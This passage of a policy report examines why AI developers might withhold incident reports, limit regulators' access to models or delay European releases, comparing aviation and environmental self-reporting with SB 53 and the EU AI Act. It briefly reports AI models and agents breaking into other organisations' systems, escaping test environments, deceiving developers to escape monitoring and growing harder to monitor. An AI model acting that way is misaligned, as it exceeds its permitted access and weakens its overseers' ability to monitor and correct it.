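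*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) addressed this kind of reluctance for information that would change a firm's share price without changing its future earnings, such as a manager's forecast. Some later models rest on the same idea, and *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes the result as "pooling" between sellers who know something bad and sellers who know nothing. Unlike the information in Dye's paper, incident data can directly reduce a developer's future earnings if published, because they can bring fines or new rules. A developer may therefore withhold them to protect its share price, to avoid fines or new rules, or for both reasons.

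For regulators, a duty to keep records is therefore at least as important as a duty to report. If every developer must log incidents and inspectors can check that it does, no developer can pretend it has no data, and regulators can again infer something from a developer's silence.

### Aviation reporting

Aviation has been persuading people to report their own mistakes for longer than any other industry. Christensen traces the first American reporting system to December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. Under the system that followed, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots and controllers send their reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them, does not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime.

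The immunity is limited. A pilot who inadvertently broke a rule can avoid a fine or suspension by showing that he or she filed a report within ten days, provided the FAA has found no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

This widely admired system provides only weak evidence that immunity increases reporting. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) quotes a 2004 finding by the US Congress's audit office that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for measuring the system's overall effectiveness. Almost thirty years of reports show that people will report on these terms, but not how many would have reported without the immunity.

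Denmark comes closer to answering that question because its rules changed twice within a few years. In 1997 the freedom of information law forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of the reports it had received, so people who reported now faced exposure in the press. Christensen, a director at the authority, says that airlines and other operators complained and that accident investigators stopped sending it additional information. In 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996. No new fine or safety rule was involved, so this is evidence about publicity more than about regulation.

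Prosecution seems to have a similar effect. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, claimed that the case caused incident reports to fall by half, according to Moxon in the aviation trade press. Eurocontrol was campaigning against such prosecutions at the time, so it had an interest in showing a large drop.

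By 2000 Danish air traffic controllers were afraid to report that they had let two aircraft come too close together, which the industry calls a loss of separation, because the authorities had prosecuted some of them for it. Sweden had about as much civilian traffic but considerably more reports. The chair of the controllers' association said on national television that her members kept quiet because they feared punishment and exposure, and a parliamentary committee asked the association to explain. *Establishment of ‘Just Culture’ Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment* (EUROCONTROL, 2006) includes an account of what happened next from Naviair, the company that employs Denmark's controllers.

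Parliament unanimously passed a law in May 2001 under which pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must report incidents and can be fined if they don't. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is protected from prosecution and from discipline at work, except after accidents, sabotage or incidents involving alcohol or drugs. The authority may not release the reports, and an official who leaks one commits an offence. To satisfy the public's right to know, the authority publishes statistics without names.

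The system opened on 15 August 2001, and Naviair received 20 reports in the first 24 hours.

| Reports in Denmark | Before | After | Was reporting already compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports from air traffic controllers | 15 a year | 980 in the first year | Only for losses of separation |
| Losses of separation | About 15 a year | 40–50 a year | Yes |
| Flight reports, mostly from pilots | Not stated | More than 75 per cent higher | No |

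After the new law, reports of losses of separation roughly tripled, to 40 to 50 a year. Those reports are the fair comparison, because the law also obliged controllers to report many kinds of event that they hadn't had to report before. Naviair itself warns against the usually quoted jump from 15 to 980 in total reports. EUROCONTROL gives the figure of 40 to 50 for two years after the change, while GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists, gives it for the first year, but the difference matters little.

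The tripling of reports is still a large effect, and it is more convincing because controllers were already legally required to report these events. More of them obeyed the law once it was safe to do so. But immunity wasn't the only change. Reports also became confidential on the same day, and Naviair wrote to every controller, briefed them all and promised to act on what they reported. Nobody tracked reporting in Sweden as a comparison. The Danish figures are therefore evidence for the combined effect of these changes, and can't show how much immunity contributed.

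The pilots' figures are harder to interpret, because compulsory reporting replaced voluntary reporting at the same time. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international aviation conference, records 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Reports continued at a similar rate in later years, and Christensen gives an average of 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

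A company that shares safety data also has to consider whether a regulator's promise of confidentiality binds anyone else, including the courts. EUROCONTROL describes two American cases in which people suing over air crashes wanted the airline's confidential safety reports. In the case over the 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, the judge provisionally decided that protecting the reporting programme mattered more, but in the case over the 1994 crash at Charlotte, the judge let the plaintiffs have the reports.

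GAIN Working Group E sets out the argument that immunity could make people more careless, because the threat of punishment gives them a reason to take care before they act. The usual reply is that punishment can't deter a mistake that nobody meant to make. That reply works well for a controller who misjudges a distance, but less well for a company, which can decide in advance how much to spend on avoiding mistakes.

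### Whether more reports meant more safety

EUROCONTROL insists that a rise in reports is a healthy sign, though it could also mean that safety is getting worse. In Denmark, the healthy explanation is much more likely, since it would be odd for actual losses of separation to triple just as the law changed. But the reports can't prove this, because there is no other measure of how many incidents occurred.

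The Danish authority does have one example of reports leading to action. The reports showed many runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. The authority found that the problem was mainly among leisure flyers at a single airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, and it began a campaign in autumn 2002. Christensen gives the yearly number of incursions in private aviation from 2002 to 2006 as 23, 52, 31, 18 and 9.

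The fall from 52 to 9 is encouraging. Pilots could have tired of reporting after 2003, but the steady total for all reports makes that less likely. The rise from 23 to 52 just after the campaign began probably means that people had become more alert to the problem, which shows how hard such numbers are to interpret. The main lesson is the more modest one that the authority found out which airport needed attention, which it might not have done before 2001.

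The best evidence on the link between reporting and safety comes from pollution control. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find a violation through their own audits, disclose it within 21 days, correct it and take steps to prevent another. It also gives them a loose assurance that it will not recommend prosecution. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

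Toffel and Short asked whether facilities that disclosed became cleaner afterwards. They matched each disclosing facility with facilities in the same industry that had disclosed nothing but had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had disclosed. They then compared how the two groups' accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as leaks from ruptured tanks, changed over the following five years.

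| Change after disclosure, relative to matched facilities | All | Clean record | Previous violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental releases per year | −20% | −23% | No significant change |
| Inspections per year | −17% | −23% | No significant change |

The companies report the accidental releases themselves, so the measure isn't fully independent. But a facility that has started to look harder for problems should report more releases, and these facilities reported fewer. It is harder to rule out that something else, such as a new manager, led a facility both to disclose and to run its tanks better. In the published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) reached the same overall conclusion, that the disclosing companies improved their compliance and deserved the lighter enforcement they received.

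In the numerical example above, a report brought $60,000 of extra regulation. For facilities with clean records, however, disclosure led to fewer inspections. If that saved a firm $20,000, it would report at any charge below $120,000. But companies could not count on fewer inspections. The EPA did not promise them, and one of its former lawyers told Toffel and Short that staff tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag".

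Short and Toffel's separate work on who uses the policy found that facilities were more likely to disclose if the EPA had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for scrutiny. They found some evidence that immunity under state law increased disclosure, but none that letting companies keep their audits out of court did. On this evidence, a threat increases reporting, as the model predicts when the threat makes the regulator more likely to discover what a company hides.

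*Corporate self-policing and the environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. It compared 551 companies that had used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that had not. The choice of comparison group may explain the different result. The companies that had not used the policy had all been caught breaking an environmental law, so regulators had been paying attention to both groups, which makes the effect of that attention hard to detect.

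That study and Pfaff and Sanchirico's both found that companies mostly disclosed failures in paperwork and seldom disclosed illegal emissions. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the policy was a bad deal for a company with a serious violation. The EPA also excluded violations that had caused serious harm, so a company responsible for one could not reduce its penalty by reporting it. A regulator can therefore receive thousands of honest reports and still miss the cases it set up the system to find.

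### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The definition is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), tampering with them, and loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is hurt. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in at the start of this section might not qualify if nobody was hurt. A developer could then leave it unreported in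 good faith, and a regulator could not call the missing report a withdrawal of cooperation.

The law also requires little detail. A report must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. California exempts the reports from its public records law, giving them the protection that Danish aviation lost in 1997. The emergency office is to publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, so there is no official count yet of how much developers are reporting.

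The AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Providers of the most powerful models must track and document such incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for the initial report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The Act also requires the authorities to keep the information they receive confidential. The duty to track and document incidents is the Act's best safeguard against withholding, because it makes it harder for a provider to claim that it has no data.

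New York's shorter deadlines will get information to officials while it is still useful, but they will also produce sparse first reports, because a company often knows little after 72 hours. A sparse first report is therefore poor evidence that the company is hiding something.

| | Most a company can pay for not reporting | Average cost of silence at a 10 per cent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
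| California | $1 million per violation | $100,000 |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | $300,000 |
| EU, provider with turnover of €10 billion | €300 million | €30 million |

The 10 per cent figure is again invented, and regulators are unlikely to impose the maximum fine every time. Even so, a large developer that expected a report to cost it more than $100,000 in new regulation would have no financial reason to obey the American laws. It might still obey to protect its reputation, or because its staff would refuse to hide an incident. SB 53 also makes silence riskier by protecting certain employees who report dangers and letting members of the public report incidents.

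Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act offers anything like the Danish immunity, which protects people because they file a report. In California, the emergency office receives the reports and the attorney general brings any case for penalties. In the EU, the AI Office both collects the reports and supervises the companies, which the Commission can fine. EUROCONTROL recommends separating the people who analyse reports from those who can punish, and by that standard the EU's arrangement gives companies more reason to be guarded than California's does.

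The comparison between aviation and AI is also limited because people withhold reports for different reasons. A Danish air traffic controller feared for her licence, and the law could remove that fear by guaranteeing that she would not be penalised for reporting. An AI developer worries that its reports will lead to new laws, which no regulator can promise to prevent. Governments that have concealed disease outbreaks for fear of travel and trade restrictions are a closer comparison.

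### The disclosures of 2026

Three companies disclosed or confirmed incidents during the summer and autumn of 2026, and in each case some time had passed since the events.

OpenAI's case has the fullest timeline. It concerned the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The event took place in June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI did. If California's deadline had applied, OpenAI would have met it only by learning of the event on or after 26 August. It would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline on any August date. But these laws cover reports to American states about particular kinds of incident, so they only show what legislators think is reasonable.

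More time probably passed before OpenAI learned of the event than after, unless the event happened at the very end of June and the company learned of it in the first days of August. Fear of regulation cannot explain why OpenAI didn't report something it hadn't noticed. It could explain weak monitoring if a company had chosen not to look, but nothing in these dates suggests that OpenAI did.

Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the breaches happened in misconfigured tests and dated back to April. In September, Google confirmed an event that had taken place in May. The public statements came at most about four months after the events in Anthropic's case and five in Google's. These dates don't show when each company found out, or whether it privately told the victims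 or a regulator before it told the public.

The delays are real, and at least some of OpenAI's came after the company knew of the incident. But the three timelines don't show that fear of regulation caused them. The same dates could result if a company was still working out what its model did, wanted to close a security hole before describing it, or had slow lawyers. A company worried about new rules might even disclose sooner, hoping to look responsible before a legislature acts.

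Conclusions drawn from disclosures are also unreliable, because disclosures leave out any incident that a company successfully concealed. If regulation does make developers secretive, the effect should be strongest among those concealed incidents.

Better evidence would require the date each company learned of each incident and a change in the threat it faced, such as the start of the Commission's fining powers on 2 August 2026. If companies then took longer to report European incidents but reported incidents elsewhere as quickly as before, investigation time and slow lawyers would be poor explanations for the delay. Three incidents are far too few for this comparison, and two of them could not be used because only the event and the public statement have dates.

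## Refusing regulators access to models and declining voluntary codes

An incident report contains only what a company noticed and chose to write down. Someone outside the company has to examine the model to check the report or find problems the company missed.

### What an outside evaluator needs

An evaluator needs at least an interface for sending the model large numbers of prompts and recording its answers. The answers show how the public version behaves. If that version refuses to break into a test server, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a safeguard stopped it. Attackers may find a way round the safeguard, so evaluators also want versions with fewer safeguards.

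Regulators need documents and staff time as well as access to the model. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed 95 of 100 hacking tasks. The figure means little unless the evaluator knows how long the model had for each task and which tools it could use. Employees can explain this, and they may mention problems that nobody wrote down. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Without this access, a regulator has to rely on the developer's account of the result.

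The timing of access also matters. Outside evaluators have usually tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model.

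Developers have reasons unrelated to regulation for limiting access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

### The Commission's talks about Mythos

When Anthropic released Mythos to about 40 organisations in April 2026, the only one outside the United States was Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). In May OpenAI offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access to Mythos.

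The newspaper El Heraldo reported this as a refusal by Anthropic, which is too strong. According to The Decoder, a Bloomberg journalist asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, whether the Commission had requested access, and he avoided the question. He said only that the two sides were having good exchanges.

Later that month Anthropic told the Commission that it needed permission from the US government. People familiar with the talks said the US administration generally opposed sharing the model with foreign governments, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*. After a meeting in San Francisco, Anthropic nevertheless offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model, and the Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June.

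The two sides still had to agree on terms. According to Info.sk, one sensitive question was what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return, but the site gives no details of that access. If Anthropic did ask for this, the request would be the closest thing in these talks to a demand for a concession. It would still not be reverse conditionality as this report defines it, because it had no apparent connection with a rule.

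The American order that cut off foreign users in June added to the delay. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September and was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the same time, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

### Why access took so long

Security is a plausible reason for Anthropic's caution. The company kept the Commission out by releasing Mythos in stages to vetted users, an approach that European guidance on systemic risks suggests, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Security can't fully explain why the British institute got access and European bodies did not, unless Anthropic trusted the institute more to protect the model, which it may have. When Politico asked what safeguards the Commission was preparing, Regnier gave no specifics.

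American limits are the best documented explanation for the delay after May. They explain less of the earlier delay, in April and early May, when the British institute was already testing Mythos. OpenAI, also an American company, gave the EU access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, so the US government wasn't blocking every transfer.

The EU's own capacity may also have been a problem. According to El Heraldo, Bart Groothuis, a liberal member of the European Parliament, argued that the EU was left out because it hadn't invested in the computing power needed to analyse a model like Mythos. The Commission seems to accept part of this criticism. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building secure test environments so it wouldn't have to rely only on what providers told it.

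Whether Anthropic had commercial motives is harder to assess. It gave early access mainly to companies that could find and repair flaws in their own software. Some of these, such as Amazon and Google, are valuable partners, and a regulator offers no comparable business. But choosing companies with widely used software also made sense for security, so the choice is weak evidence of Anthropic's priorities.

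Anthropic may also have been wary of giving evidence that could lead to a fine. Neither the British institute nor ENISA can fine a company under the AI Act, but the AI Office's findings can lead to a fine by the Commission. OpenAI was apparently less worried, since Regnier named the AI Office as one possible recipient of its model. Two later events don't fit this explanation well. ENISA received Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the Commission gained the power to fine, when a company afraid of fines might have pulled back. Fear of fines also can't explain why Anthropic left the British institute out of testing the newer Mythos 5.1.

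American restrictions and security concerns therefore probably account for more of the delay than the AI Act does. Anthropic declined to comment when ENISA got access, so this conclusion rests on the order of events and on unnamed sources.

### Signing or refusing the Code of Practice

Talks about Mythos were private, but companies had to decide publicly whether to sign the Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

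Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, objecting that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. Google signed the whole Code but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. Its complaints were similar to Meta's, but it lobbied without withholding cooperation.

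Meta's refusal is hard to classify as withdrawal. The company took away nothing it had previously given, and without the AI Act there would have been no Code to sign. Its stated reasons fit cost avoidance, because signing would have meant taking on what Meta saw as extra duties. They also fit self-protection, since a company that promises specific measures gives the regulator specific things to check. In his statement, Kaplan named no change that would have persuaded Meta to sign, so leverage is a less likely motive, although a public refusal by such a large company does put pressure on the Commission.

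Refusing has so far had few visible consequences. The Commission could not fine anyone for the first year. It had warned that companies outside the Code might receive more requests for information, because the AI Office would know less about how they comply. But the Commission has not named the recipients of its first requests, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta got more questions than the signatories.

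### Missing training-data summaries

The AI Act also requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used to train their models, whether or not they have signed the Code. Outsiders can use these summaries to compare companies' actions with their promises.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, counted the public summaries five days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 and listed 20 models that AIAL thought should have had a summary but did not. If each summary covered one model, about a third of the models would lack one. The true share is probably lower, because Google and others use one summary for a family of models. The count excluded older models, whose providers have until 2027 to publish one.

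AIAL also found that many more providers had published summaries by the time enforcement began. This suggests that the prospect of a fine encouraged compliance, though some of the new summaries may have accompanied new models. xAI had published one despite declining the Code's transparency chapter. OpenAI, which had signed, had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, possibly because it regarded them as versions of the same model.

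The 38 summaries the researchers assessed averaged a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The official template calls for the internet domains a company collected data from, but no provider named specific websites. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version, so a publisher can't check whether its pages were in the training data.

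This resembles the outcome predicted in the earlier model, where a company replies but says little. But companies may not be writing mainly for the AI Office. AIAL found that no summary mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. A developer that expects copyright claims has a reason to be vague even if it doesn't fear the Commission.

AIAL found only one training summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei had all recently released models. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, but an open licence doesn't remove the duty to publish a summary, as Arab48 explains. A company with little revenue in Europe may decide that the work isn't worth it, or that the EU would struggle to collect a fine. Avoiding costs is therefore the most natural guess at the motive, but no one can tell from a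 missing summary whether a company rejected the rule or never paid attention to it.

### When a request becomes a duty

In May the Commission could only ask for access, but since 2 August it has been able to demand documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a provider can be fined for ignoring a request, giving a misleading or incomplete answer, or obstructing an evaluation. In serious cases the Office can restrict a model's availability in the EU.

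Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled its first requests, sent in late August, "Simple request for information". The title is confusing because requests to providers of general-purpose models are legally binding. Under the part of the Act on certain AI systems, companies don't have to answer a simple request, although they can be fined for a misleading answer.

One set of questions concerned model security, independent testing and monitoring after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training-data summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. It required them to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with European copyright law. Some of the August requests went to Chinese companies, according to Arab48.

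DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that all the companies had answered the questions on safety and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. Every company had therefore replied within eleven weeks, whereas ENISA waited five months for Mythos. This comparison makes the new powers look somewhat more effective than they are, because answering a letter is much easier than handing over a dangerous model. Still, none of the companies openly defied the request.

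It is less clear whether they answered fully. In October the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. On 6 November the Office sent both companies the further questions about incidents described earlier in this report. Uuk notes that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

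Virkkunen said OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She did not accuse the companies of hiding anything. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. Gaps in a company's reports may therefore come from weak monitoring.

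A company may also withhold information because it disagrees with regulators about what the law covers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life. A company that disagrees could leave such an escape out of its reports in good faith, and the AI Office would find it hard to prove otherwise until a court settles the question.

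The Commission does not seem to have used its strongest tool, the power to evaluate models, yet. In November the open letter that Uuk summarised was still urging it to follow the information requests with evaluations. Until it does, its access to dangerous models will continue to depend largely on agreements like the one with ENISA.

### Letting evaluators into the company

While the Commission was sending its requests, two developers promised much greater access to evaluators of their own choosing. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September.

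In difficult negotiations over the details, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic later became more flexible, and on 15 October it announced that it had begun giving employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

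| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Internal access | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records for agreed questions; no internal Slack messages |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

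Anthropic has largely kept its promise in METR's case, but its other evaluators get much less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrowly defined work and needs approval to publish. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which will pay for its evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators opposed such commercial ties in an open letter.

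OpenAI has not yet given the access that Altman promised. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce's project lasts only six weeks. The title of Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also suggests that full embedding is still to come.

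Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, but he had also been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The agreements do give outsiders some valuable rights. Apollo can explain publicly what it could not examine, and METR can set its own priorities when looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run.

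### Whether the pledges were pre-emption

The timing is consistent with pre-emption. Altman made his pledge as details of the Hugging Face attack were alarming the public, and political pressure increased afterwards. Both companies signed a White House accord in September that included a promise of independent audits, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating the industry. In November California sued OpenAI over what the state said were 80 incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* claims that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act. But in the sentence the article quotes, OpenAI says only that the assessments support its commitments under the accord.

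Amodei's conduct fits it less well. He has proposed legislation himself, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which would be odd if he wanted to prevent it. He might still hope to influence the design of a law, or want one that binds Anthropic's competitors. In Europe, the pledges came too late to prevent a rule. Virkkunen pointed out in Lisbon that developers of the most capable models already have to use outside experts to test them, so embedded evaluators may simply be a way to comply there. Both companies also needed to repair their reputations after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, whether or not legislators were interested.

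OpenAI's case fits pre-emption somewhat better, but the later narrowing of access complicates that reading. If a greater threat simply produced more cooperation, the terms should have become more generous between September and November. They may not have because few legislators can tell employee-like access from access to a selected set of files, so a company can get most of the political benefit of a promise before it has to deliver. OpenAI may also have been protecting itself, since a company under investigation has good reason to keep outsiders away from its internal messages. OpenAI has not given either explanation, and ordinary worries about trade secrets could have produced the same terms.

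The pledges do not give regulators the same access. METR's six staff can use Anthropic's internal systems, but the AI Office will see only what METR publishes after redactions. Hungary has proposed making outside evaluators in AI laboratories part of Europe's safety rules. Such a law could let the evaluators report to a government, and it would prevent a company from ending the arrangement at will. The evaluators' findings could then also lead to a fine, a problem that Anthropic avoided by choosing METR.

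## Keeping AI products out of a market and moving training abroad

A developer can also keep a new model out of a country, or train it somewhere the country's law may not reach. Opponents of AI rules often predict both. The evidence about late and missing products is fairly good, but there is very little about moving training abroad.

### Eight years of releases

The most thorough count is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of these releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK.

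The researchers searched public sources for the most likely reason for each delay or non-release. Of 68 cases, they tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other factors, such as scarce computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, while three had no stated cause. These are outsiders' judgements about motive, and the report had no formal peer review. Public explanations of a delay often come from the company itself, which may find it easier to blame a regulator than to admit problems with its product.

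The 68 cases appear to be the EU and UK totals added together. Eleven per cent of 375 is about 41 and 7 per cent is about 26, which makes 67, and rounding could explain the difference. A model that reached both markets late would then be counted twice, so as few as 41 different models could be affected.

Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, attributed the whole 11 per cent to data protection rules, which overstates the result because the figure includes delays with other causes. If the European cases had the same mix of causes as all 68 cases, regulation of every kind would account for about 9 per cent of releases.

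Meta delayed or withheld about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. Europeans rarely had to wait for the best model available. The UK never waited for the model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ranking that combines many tests. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European software developers could use the model from the day of its American release.

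Delays also became rarer over time, and GovAI found no public release from the first five months of 2026 that reached the EU or the UK late. GovAI suggests this is because the companies had grown from research groups into businesses with compliance departments, and because regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was the main regulatory barrier to launching AI products there, especially when companies wanted to train on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video ran into more trouble than text models. The UK kept almost the same law after leaving the EU but had fewer delays. GovAI attributes the difference to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower answers there about what the law requires. Market size can't explain it, since a company avoiding costs should be quicker to skip the smaller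 market. If GovAI is right, how regulators apply a law can affect product launches as much as its text does.

The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed model releases. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only ten of the 96 months, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports their caution that enforcement could still create barriers. Companies had known for years that the Act was coming, since it was proposed in April 2021, but the prospect of the law did not visibly keep their models out of Europe.

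### Waiting for legal clarity or applying pressure

When a company holds back a model, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is waiting to learn if the model is legal or trying to get the law changed. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images and sound as well as text, in the EU. According to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*, Meta still planned to release them in the UK and to offer Europeans a text-only version. Meta objected to how long EU regulators took to interpret the GDPR, and suggested that the law itself was not the problem.

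Legal uncertainty explains this choice well, since Meta released the model it considered legally safe and held back the one it was unsure about. But complaining about slow regulators is also a way to hurry them. A month earlier, Meta had paused plans to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts at the Irish data protection authority's request, so it was already in a dispute that withholding a product might help it win.

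Google's chatbot Bard launched late in the EU in 2023 because Google had given the Irish authority too little information, not because Google chose to withhold it. In June, Google told the authority that it intended to launch Bard in the EU that week. The authority replied that Bard would not launch that week because it had received no detailed briefing and had not seen Google's assessment of the privacy risks, according to TRPlane, a small technology site. Bard launched there in July. By then, Europeans had been using ChatGPT for months under the same law.

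OpenAI kept its video generator Sora out of the EU and the UK when it launched it in December 2024. Fortune (2025) called Sora the latest casualty of European regulation. OpenAI released it in both markets about eleven weeks later, at the end of February, without any change in the law. This suggests that the company was using the short delay to prepare to comply or to add capacity.

Some delays last much longer. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta's chatbots for WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the United States. The consumer organisation BEUC and the privacy group noyb answer complaints about such delays by saying developers should make products that protect customers' safety and privacy. They have a point, because a company may have used the delay to improve its product to meet the law. In that case the regulator has gained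 cooperation, even though the delay would count in GovAI's 11 per cent.

### Releases since August 2026

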